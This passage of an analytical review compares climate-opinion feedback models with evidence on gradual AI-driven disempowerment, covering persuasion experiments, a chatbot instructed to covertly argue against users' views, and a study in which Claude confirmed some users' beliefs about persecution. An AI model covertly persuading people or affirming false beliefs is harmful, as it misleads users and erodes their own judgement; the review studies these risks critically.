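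Disagreement in such a test would be informative, because it would show that the choice of module matters. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose that each model's projection is wrong by the sum of two errors, one that all the models share and one of its own. If both typically amount to 0.5°C, the average of *n* models is typically wrong by

√(0.5² + 0.5²/*n*)

which is 0.71°C for one model and 0.52°C for ten. Even a thousand models would leave an error of 0.5°C. The shared error also doesn't show in the differences between the models, so a group that agreed closely could still be wrong by the same half a degree.

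These models could easily share errors. Bauch and Anand co-wrote the binary test, the spectrum model, the regional model and the 2019 model by Bury and colleagues. The parts of the wealth model of the forest come from two earlier papers. Most of the models use some form of the replicator equation, and several use the same simple carbon cycle. Treating each model as independent evidence would give their shared assumptions far more weight than the evidence justifies. For the same reason, the share of models that project a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome.

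A useful collection would therefore include models with different basic mechanisms. In some, people would respond to their bills before they respond to the weather, and in some, governments would ignore public opinion. Models of AI-driven disempowerment would need similar variety, because even a hundred opinion modules would fail to capture the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe if they all assumed that public opinion keeps its present influence over companies and the state.

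The climate models in this section differ in how they treat categories, groups, regions and tipping, but they all assume that a hotter planet makes people more willing to mitigate. Comparing the models cannot test that assumption, so researchers have to look at how people have responded to actual heat, floods and fires.

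## Field evidence on the links the models assume

Researchers can't randomly assign extreme weather to see how voters react, so most compare people who have been through it with people who haven't. This yields a correlation that may have other causes. A few come closer to a causal estimate by using a disaster that hit some places and missed similar ones, or by giving a random group of survey respondents information that the others don't get.

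### Extreme weather, opinion and votes

The broadest survey evidence supports the models' assumption that warming makes people more concerned. Dablander's *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide* (2025) analysed answers from 128,093 people in 142 countries. People who had experienced a hazard such as a heatwave were more likely to call climate change a very serious threat than people in the same country who had not. The pattern was consistent across eleven types of hazard. But people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to remember hot weather as a heatwave, so existing concern may explain some of the reported experience.

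Xia, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change*, pooled 302 estimates from 70 articles. The average correlation between experience and perception was 0.098, so experience accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's views. Studies that relied on people's own reports found stronger correlations than studies of actual victims, as one would expect if worry shapes memory. There were also signs of publication bias, and if studies with weak results went unpublished, the true average is lower.

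People can worry about the climate without supporting climate policy. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policy. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared when the researchers controlled for land area and belief in climate change.

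People who blamed extreme weather on climate change did support climate policy more, but the causation could run in either direction, since supporters of climate policy may be quicker to blame a flood on climate change. The exposure result is also a weaker test of the models than it looks. Nearly everyone in every country had been through a heatwave, so exposure to heatwaves differed little between countries. The models also assume that people respond to *increasing* exposure, whereas Cologna and colleagues measured average exposure over several decades.

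The best causal evidence comes from the floods of July 2021 in western Germany, which killed more than 180 people two months before a federal election. The Journal of Politics' *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* summarises a study by Hilbig and Riaz, which used a survey of over 600,000 Germans and local election results. Direct exposure to the floods had a negligible effect on climate concern and on voting for the Green Party. Even in the worst-hit region, the Greens gained only about two percentage points more than in unaffected counties of the same state. Green support rose nationwide after the floods, but the rise lasted two weeks, according to the abstract of the journal article, *Natural Disasters and Green Party Support*.

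Methorst and Thum's *Flooding the vote* followed individual voters through the same disaster and found larger effects. Exposure raised the likelihood of voting Green by four to five points among people who had not done so before, and lowered it among previous Green voters. These opposite shifts explain part of the weak average result, but probably not most of it. If a tenth of voters had previously voted Green, their support would have to fall by about 40 points to cancel a gain of 4.5 points among everyone else. Methorst and Thum also attribute the weak average to people who left the flooded areas, because they reacted most strongly but studies that compare places count them as unaffected.

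Voters hit by a disaster may mainly want help with rebuilding. Hilbig and Riaz found that the flood benefited incumbents who promised reconstruction money. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that a disaster in the same quarter as a US mayoral election raised the sitting mayor's vote share by over six points, while earlier disasters had no detectable effect. Swiss voters in areas hit by local disasters became more supportive of climate measures in referendums, but this effect was gone after ten months.

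Ordinary warmth may also affect elections. *The centripetal pull of climate* (Dueñas, Galindo-Silva and Mandel, 2025) studied European Parliament elections from 1989 to 2019, comparing each region with its own past and with other regions of the same country. Each day above 10°C that replaced a cooler one in the year before an election added 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to the vote for liberal and social democratic parties, while right-wing parties lost votes. The design supports a causal reading, but the size of the effect is hard to believe, because ten such days would shift 2 to 8 per cent of the vote. Extreme heat was also associated with fewer votes for Green parties, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heat increased demand for climate policy.

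People respond weakly partly because they get used to the weather. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, compared local temperatures in the United States with over two billion social media posts. People remarked on temperatures that were unusual by the standards of recent years, not of earlier decades. They stopped commenting on unusual heat, but their posts remained just as negative during it, so they had not become comfortable in it. When the researchers applied this moving baseline to climate projections, the perceived anomaly stayed close to zero throughout the century. The study is good evidence for the shifting baseline that several opinion modules use, at least for temperature in one country. It doesn't show how quickly people forget a flood, or whether those who stop posting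 about heat also stop supporting climate policy.

A model's results can depend more on how long a reaction lasts than on how strong it is. In *Tipping to Climate Action*, extreme events have long-lasting effects and nearly double the committed share of the population. The same number of events would raise that share much less if each effect were shorter.

| Duration of an event's effect | Events still having an effect, on average | Committed share |
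|---|---|---|
| 500 days (the model) | 6.2 | 18.6% |
| 300 days (roughly the Swiss limit) | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| 14 days (the German surge) | 0.2 | 10.2% |

Society tips in that model at about 31 per cent, which requires the effects of roughly 15 events to overlap. If each effect lasted two weeks, that would almost never happen. The German figure may be too short, since it measures support for a party rather than commitment to climate action, but none of the field evidence suggests an effect lasting 500 days.

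Extreme weather probably raises perceived risk slightly in most countries. Researchers have not established whether its effect on policy support and votes is positive or negative, and the effects they have found have usually faded within a year.

### What people think other people think

Social norms in the models depend on what others do or believe, which real people have to guess. For the Global Climate Change Survey in 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many of 100 fellow citizens they thought would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, report that 69 per cent of people were willing but that the average guess was 43 per cent. In their reanalysis, which counts every country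 equally, the average gap was 28.7 percentage points.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, asked a related question in its World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. The foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of people in high-income countries considered climate change a very serious threat, but only 20 per cent thought that most other people in their country did. In the United States the figures were 51 and 10 per cent.

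The foundation describes this as a hidden consensus, but the gap looks more like an error than it is because respondents were asked what "most people" think, not how many people think it. In France, 49 per cent saw a very serious threat and 14 per cent believed that most people did. Since 49 per cent is not a majority, those who said that most people did not were right. The gap clearly shows misperception only where a solid majority holds the view, as in Portugal, where 66 per cent did and only 24 per cent realised it.

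The two surveys also differ on where misperception is worst. In the World Risk Poll, the gap was within five points in every income group except high-income countries. In the Global Climate Change Survey, it was 44 points in Guinea and 42 in Afghanistan but 13 in France. One survey asked about a threat and the other about money, so a modeller can't apply the size of a country's gap on one question to another.

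Much of the error in people's guesses about others' climate action may have nothing to do with the climate. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, run by Tiede, Maur and Betsch. In the first, 37 per cent said they would donate 1 per cent of their income to the conservation charity WWF, and people guessed that 34 per cent would say so. When respondents had the chance to donate, 4 per cent did, and people guessed 23 per cent. *New study on climate action published* (University of Erfurt) attributes the errors to people shifting extreme values towards the middle, so that they underestimate majorities and overestimate minorities.

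A straight line through those two results gives

guess = 22 + actual share / 3

with both in per cent. For an actual share of 69 per cent the formula predicts a guess of 45, very close to the 43 in the global survey. Two points are a thin basis for a formula, and it overstates the errors in other data. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries about belief in human-caused climate change. People underestimated that belief by 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. These were the countries with the smallest and largest majorities, 71 and 88 per cent, so the direction fits even though the formula predicts much larger gaps.

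If people do guess roughly like this, the norm term in the replicator equation needs changing. In that equation, the norm starts to favour mitigation once half the population mitigates. With the formula above, people would not believe that mitigators were in the majority until 85 per cent of people mitigated, so norms would help later supporters less than the models assume. A movement of 5 per cent would look like 23 per cent, so its first supporters would also face less pressure to conform.

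It is harder to establish whether people then copy what they believe others do. In the Global Climate Change Survey, people who guessed one percentage point higher for the share of others willing to contribute were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If this link were causal, closing the 26-point global gap between the guessed and actual shares would make another 12 per cent of people willing. But willing people may assume that others resemble them.

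Experiments can separate the two explanations, and their results conflict. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting Americans' misperceptions raised their willingness to act. In Tiede's experiments, people who learned that 68 per cent of others were willing to donate became more willing themselves, but did not donate more. Geiger and colleagues gave people real polling results for their country and found almost no effect. The exception was a slight increase in willingness to voice an opinion, and the interval around that estimate included zero.

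The donation result deserves some caution. If only 4 per cent of people donate, a group of 1,000 contains about 40 donors, and an increase to 50 could easily be chance. Telling people a number once is also very different from having them live among neighbours who have changed their habits. Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher quoted by Milligan, suggests that visible behaviour may influence people more than private donations do.

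The evidence for misperception is strong and comes from every region, although the size of the misperception varies with the question. Beliefs about others probably have a positive effect on what people say they would do, but no one has shown a reliable effect on what they actually do. None of these studies measures the social learning rate. Varying that rate changed peak warming by more than a degree in Bury and colleagues' model.

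### From opinion to policy and back

Countries where more people think their compatriots should fight global warming have passed more climate laws, but the correlation is only 0.20 across 122 countries. It could also arise because laws change norms, or because rich interest groups and competent ministries influence both. Dueñas and colleagues found that liberal and social democratic parties gave more space to the climate in their manifestos after unusually warm periods, while other parties did not, but this added attention may not lead to new laws.

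Officials also have to guess what the public wants. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute to climate*, found that people who attended the UN's main environmental meeting in 2024 underestimated this willingness, as the general public does. If ministers do too, policy responds to a more reluctant electorate than the real one. A model that feeds measured opinion directly into policy leaves out officials' guesses about that opinion.

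Support also depends on the policy. In the survey by Cologna and colleagues, 82 per cent of people very much supported protecting forests and land, and 75 per cent very much supported more use of sustainable energy. Only 29 per cent very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22 per cent taxes on foods such as beef and dairy. Most models with a political component convert general support into a carbon price, which is among the least popular climate policies.

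France's fuel-tax protests show that introducing a tax can turn people against it. The economists Douenne and Fabre surveyed French people after the protests and found that most rejected even a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return in equal payments to every adult. People overestimated what they would lose and wrongly believed that the tax would hurt the poor most. The simulated households in the model by Konc and colleagues judge a policy by its true effect on their budget, so they would have supported this tax more readily.

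Experience with a charge can raise or lower public support for it. Most people in Stockholm opposed a charge on driving into the city before a trial in 2006, and then voted narrowly to keep it. Drivers had seen traffic fall within days, whereas people who pay a carbon tax can't see its effect on the climate. Canada's carbon charge on household fuels started in 2019 and came with regular rebates, but it became so unpopular that the government scrapped it in April 2025.

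Cases of rising support are also a biased sample. Researchers can measure support for a policy after ten years only if the policy lasts that long, and the policies that provoke the most anger may not. Comparing support before and after adoption only for policies that survived would therefore overstate how much adoption raises support.

The economist Jeroen van den Bergh, who worked on the model by Konc and colleagues, thinks the type of carbon price matters. His lecture slides, *Political economy of carbon pricing*, describe carbon taxes as low and unstable, and carbon markets, in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits, as harder for governments to cancel. In a carbon market, voters see the limit on emissions rather than the future price. The European Union's market survived the 2022 energy crisis, but the slides offer little data beyond such examples. He also observes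 that most research on policy support covers "static opinions about static policy", which explains why modellers have so little data to fit this loop to.

Public opinion probably has a positive effect on policy in democracies, but the evidence is mostly correlational and doesn't give a usable estimate of the effect's size. Laws also affect opinion, but they can gain support through visible benefits or lose it through visible drawbacks, so a single positive coefficient for this effect is hard to justify in any country.

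### Concern and policy since 2021

The years 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest on record. In most of the models, a run like that should raise support for mitigation or at least slow its decline. The evidence from the World Risk Poll is mixed.

| Country group | "Very serious" threat, 2019 | 2025 | "Very" or "somewhat" serious, 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 49% | 47% | 68% | 67% |
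| Lower-middle-income | 37% | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| Upper-middle-income | 36% | 36% | 65% | 79% |
| High-income | 54% | 49% | 82% | 79% |
| World | 41% | 40% | 69% | 75% |

Overall concern reached its highest level in the poll's four editions, but the share of people who see a *very* serious threat has hardly changed. The increase is in mild concern and in middle-income countries, and Lloyd's Register Foundation attributes much of it to China. Chinese respondents have answered online since 2023, when the worldwide share of "don't know" answers fell from 19 to 12 per cent, so some of the increase may come from the change of method.

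Between 2023 and 2025, strong concern about climate change fell significantly in 23 of 50 high-income countries, and by at least ten points in eight, including the United Kingdom, Spain, Canada and New Zealand. Moore and colleagues used surveys from this kind of country to fit their model of opinion and policy, which projects much stronger climate policy over the next two decades.

Several governments have weakened their climate policies over the same period. Besides Canada's decision, the US Congress voted in July 2025 for an early end to tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars. New Zealand lifted its ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration, and the European Union agreed to delay a carbon price on heating and road fuels by a year, to 2028. Most of these retreats were partial. Canada, for example, kept its carbon price for large industrial polluters. A model rule that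 policy can never loosen is therefore wrong, as is a rule that an unfriendly government abolishes everything at once.

Falling concern may have made these decisions easier in Canada and New Zealand, or the cost of living may have driven both the decisions and the fall in concern. Public concern is not enough to protect a policy, and no single rule for converting opinion into policy fits both the United States and China. About half of Americans saw climate change as a very serious threat in the year Congress cut the tax credits. Only 23 per cent of people in China did, and that same year the government extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium.

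Carbon prices are a poor measure of political will. A permit in the EU's market cost about €33 at the start of 2021, briefly more than €100 in February 2023 and less than €60 a year later. These swings came from gas prices and industrial demand, under an emissions cap that politicians had set in advance, rather than from comparable changes in political commitment. Anyone who fits a model to a few years of such prices could easily mistake an energy shock for a change in how governments respond to voters.

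Many models produce a steady rise in support. No such rise has appeared in the rich countries since 2021, and elsewhere the increase has been mostly in mild concern. Four editions of one poll over six years can't rule out the later surge that models with a threshold predict, but they are evidence against a single worldwide response to temperature. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who saw climate change as a very serious threat rose by 24 percentage points in Vietnam and fell by 29 in Tunisia.

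## Evidence on AI-driven loss of human influence across economy, politics and culture

Field studies have tested the climate loop one link at a time and found some links weaker than the models assume. The claim that AI could gradually disempower people also depends on separate links between the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues support these links mostly with history and analogy. In 2026, several research groups published measurements relevant to a few of them.

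### Why institutions might stop needing people

People influence companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott products or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people matters more, although it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Governments, for example, need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

People earn money mainly by working and spend it on what they want, so companies produce what people want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but AI may come to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Companies that kept humans in charge would then lose business to companies that didn't. Employers and students who expect AI to take over an occupation invest less in training for it, which could speed up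 the shift to AI.

People might still grow richer, through shares or government payments, while losing their say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would not show up in the usual statistics, because GDP would keep rising. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

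If people lose economic weight to AI, they could also lose political influence in two ways. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages also have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Evidence for this second mechanism comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their people. However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, run the administration and serve in the army, and AI could remove those needs too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and governments would no longer face this check if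 machines did those jobs.

The argument about culture draws on evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves, so the survival of an idea depends less on the survival of the people who hold it. Getting news, advice and companionship from AI may also change what people want, including what they ask of governments. Voters attached to an AI companion, for instance, might oppose restrictions on it.

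The state could reinforce both losses even while trying to repair them. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If it instead regulates AI-generated media to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens see. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it is another reason they doubt that the three systems will keep each other in check. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They live largely on state payments and do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. It is less clear whether a whole population could keep that kind of influence.

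An appendix to the paper lists six links between the three systems. The table gives one way each link could reduce human influence and the support for it so far.

| Link | Possible effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Companies lobby, and governments need wage earners less | Historical analogy |
| Economy to culture | Companies use AI systems and media platforms to shape opinion | Experiments on persuasion, but not on the effect of wealth |
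| Culture to state | Voters stop demanding protection of human influence | Argued |
| Culture to economy | People come to prefer AI products and companions | Argued |
| State to economy | Governments distribute AI wealth and gain leverage over recipients | Argued |
| State to culture | Governments control more of what people see | Historical examples, with AI's effect argued |

### The missing resistance

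Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind contain only reinforcing feedback and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society only receives the results.

The critique names several processes that could slow, divert or reverse the slide towards disempowerment. One is how the public interprets events. If depositors believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly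 to demand rules on AI. The workers at risk today are often highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise.

The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. Jedlička expects these institutional differences to put countries on different paths rather than lead to one global outcome. Psychological reactions could speed up or slow the loss of human influence. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance.

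The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which the *expectation* of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the technology arrives. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent the outcome it predicts, as a climate forecast can.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and social norms that favour human influence, so the charge that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Their paper also partly answers the critique, which came out more than a year later. Strikes and protests work because employers and governments need people's cooperation, and AI would reduce that need. An automated security force might also stop a protest before it grew, and countries that held back on AI could lose out to those that didn't.

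This answer is strongest for a late stage, when people have already lost much of their leverage. Resistance could come earlier, while strikes still cost employers money. The outcome therefore depends on whether people mobilise faster than their leverage declines, and neither paper estimates how fast either happens. The historical cases don't settle the question, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Jedlička doesn't offer a predictive model, and accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

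Climate modellers have faced the same difficulty. Moore and colleagues, for example, left out the backlash against energy prices. In both fields, the choice of which feedback loops to include can determine the result before anyone estimates a parameter.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

If companies could use AI to change political opinions cheaply, they could more easily turn their economic power into political power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, on how persuasive AI is at its best. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

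The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

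AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them.

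When the researchers contacted some participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of AI decays exponentially, it halves roughly every three and a half months, although two measurements are too few to confirm that pattern.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use than a 15-minute policy debate. They built their own chatbot platform, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified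 chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

| Treatment | Shift on the attitude scale | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

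The covert effect on the attitude scale was barely distinguishable from zero. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of people never received the treatment, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Brief mentions also persuaded people less than a sustained argument. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A model in which opinion change is proportional to the number of messages would therefore mispredict this case.

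Timing probably exaggerates the contrast between 1 and 21 points. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some covert messages were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the 21-point shift faded as fast as the effects in the British experiments, it would fall to about 3 points after ten months.

Velez and colleagues also found that people in the covert group were more likely to see the chatbot as biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and there was no detectable drop in the group's use of the chatbot during the experiment. Even so, this resistance is evidence for the kind of balancing feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios lack.

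The experiment makes it less likely that a company could shift public opinion just by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions, which is the simplest version of the cultural argument. It covered one issue for two months, so it doesn't test whether AI slowly changes which ideas spread across a whole culture. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it, and even a one-point shift can decide a close election.

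These experiments also don't show who would gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour wealthy organisations, or the companies that build the systems and decide which positions they will argue for. It could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Neither study measured how much additional influence money buys, which a model of the economy's effect on culture needs. Lackner and colleagues had the same problem with energy lobbying, whose effect on opinion they couldn't distinguish from zero.

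### Reliance on AI for judgement

People can also lose influence by handing over their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define disempowerment more narrowly than that paper does. A person is "situationally" disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This can happen in a single conversation and needn't last. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and then a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk of each problem in the rest.

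| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that people had acted against their values | 0.018% |

In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them. In others, people asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. Some of them later expressed regret. The researchers found no sign that anyone's value judgements had become distorted.

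Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor measure of reliance in personal decisions.

Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But classifier errors could make the rates too high. In the validation test, more than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Although that is good agreement, if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

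In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train models to earn such ratings, they could encourage more of the same behaviour and create a reinforcing feedback loop. The study measured the ratings but not their effect on later models.

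Sharma and colleagues link these findings to a loss of influence over society by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams defer to AI on questions of value, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. The researchers didn't test this link. A modeller could use the data to set a rough starting level for individual reliance, but not to measure how reliance affects voting or policy.

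### The US labour share

The labour share, the part of income that goes to pay and benefits, is the most familiar measure of workers' economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed close to 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. The official quarterly series has varied more. It has now reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, and Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, give earlier values from the same agency's data.

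| Period | US labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | Mostly 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 release, so later revisions may have changed it slightly. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Because the two measures differ, the gap between 52.8 and 49.6 per cent does not show a fall within three months.

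The timing of the fall in the US labor share is evidence against AI as the main cause. The share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since early 2000, and at least 7 of those points were lost by the 2010s, before chatbots were widely used. Federal Reserve official Barr similarly dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), thinks even recent productivity gains predate AI.

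AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but a national total can't distinguish its effect from that of trade, market concentration, weaker unions or an ordinary swing in profits. Corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Crosby. A better test would compare companies or industries that adopted AI at different speeds.

A falling labour share is also an imperfect sign of lost human influence, because people own most of the companies that receive the rest of the income. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Still, the long decline could help to test the argument's next step, from lost economic influence to lost political influence. Researchers could compare countries to see whether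 governments became less responsive to wage earners as labour's share of income fell. A clear effect would support this step even if AI had caused none of the decline.

### From causal stories to equations

Two papers from 2026 develop the argument as chains of cause and effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, focuses on culture. AI systems displace people as makers of stories and images, as editors who decide what others see, and as conversation partners. They also spread ideas faster than societies can learn to resist harmful ones, reproduce biases in their training data, and generate material that trains later systems. These cultural changes lead to different politics, looser regulation and more use of AI, which changes culture further.

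Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because the loss of human influence there is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but if AI changes what they want, they may feel that nothing is wrong. This worry is coherent but difficult to test, since people could be content in either a healthy culture or a captured one. The paper proposes an index of human cultural influence that averages measures of who produces culture, who selects it, how much people interact with each other, and how diverse the results are. The index could track a decline, but it has no equation for how one year's culture affects the next.

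The paper's main example is Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared conversations with Sydney online, these conversations entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could easily imitate Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example but add that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. The case therefore contains a balancing feedback as well as a reinforcing one.

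*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to overrule AI. Systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems. Officials delegate decisions to AI to keep up, lose expertise through lack of practice, and then delegate even more. Meanwhile, the values developers built into the systems stay fixed as people's values change.

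This paper goes beyond a verbal account. Its appendix has two state variables, the human capacity to contest AI's decisions, *C*, and the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, *D*. In a year when officials don't use their capacity,

*C*(next year) = *C* × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where δ is the loss from delegation and α the loss from disuse. In other years α drops out. Delegation rises as capacity falls, and also rises with the attention that AI draws to crises, which is exogenous. With the baseline values, δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, full delegation and disuse destroy 17 per cent of capacity a year and leave 6 per cent after 15 years.

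Sahoo reports that capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years on baseline settings, 8 to 12 on pessimistic ones and 40 to 50 on optimistic ones. Sahoo treats the fact that this threshold appears in all three cases as a sign of robustness. But the equation has no term that can raise *C*, so as long as officials keep delegating, capacity eventually falls below any threshold above zero. The decline is an assumption of the model, just as eventual mitigation was in the climate model by Bury and colleagues. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo projects under the most ambitious reforms.

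The evidence behind the numbers is also weak. Sahoo takes δ and α from studies of outsourcing, staff turnover and forgetting, several of which cover individuals or companies over weeks or months. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one source for the rate at which unused skills fade, is about short-term memory and argues against decay over time. The historical test uses US federal spending on prevention. According to the paper, this fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Most of that period also came before governments could delegate much to capable AI.

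According to the abstract, simulations show the mechanisms operating across economic, political and cultural systems at once. But the printed equations contain no variable for the economy or for culture, and the paper describes the cascade between the three systems only in words.

A non-exhaustive search of preprints for coupled models of AI-driven disempowerment found no published equations or simulation that join any two of the three systems. The closest candidates each cover one part. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic projection, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which AI gradually takes over every task. In this projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence of safety. Ishizaki and Sugiyama model self-improving AI systems, but Jedlička points out that they assume limited resources are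 the only outside disruption to the process.

Climate economists have come closer to the structure needed to model disempowerment. Dávila-Fernández and colleagues connect wages, opinion and a tax in one feedback loop, and Lackner and colleagues link an industry's size to its influence over opinion. Neither model has a variable for how much the government depends on its citizens, so public opinion's power over policy stays the same throughout each simulation.

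## A worked example of a coupled disempowerment model

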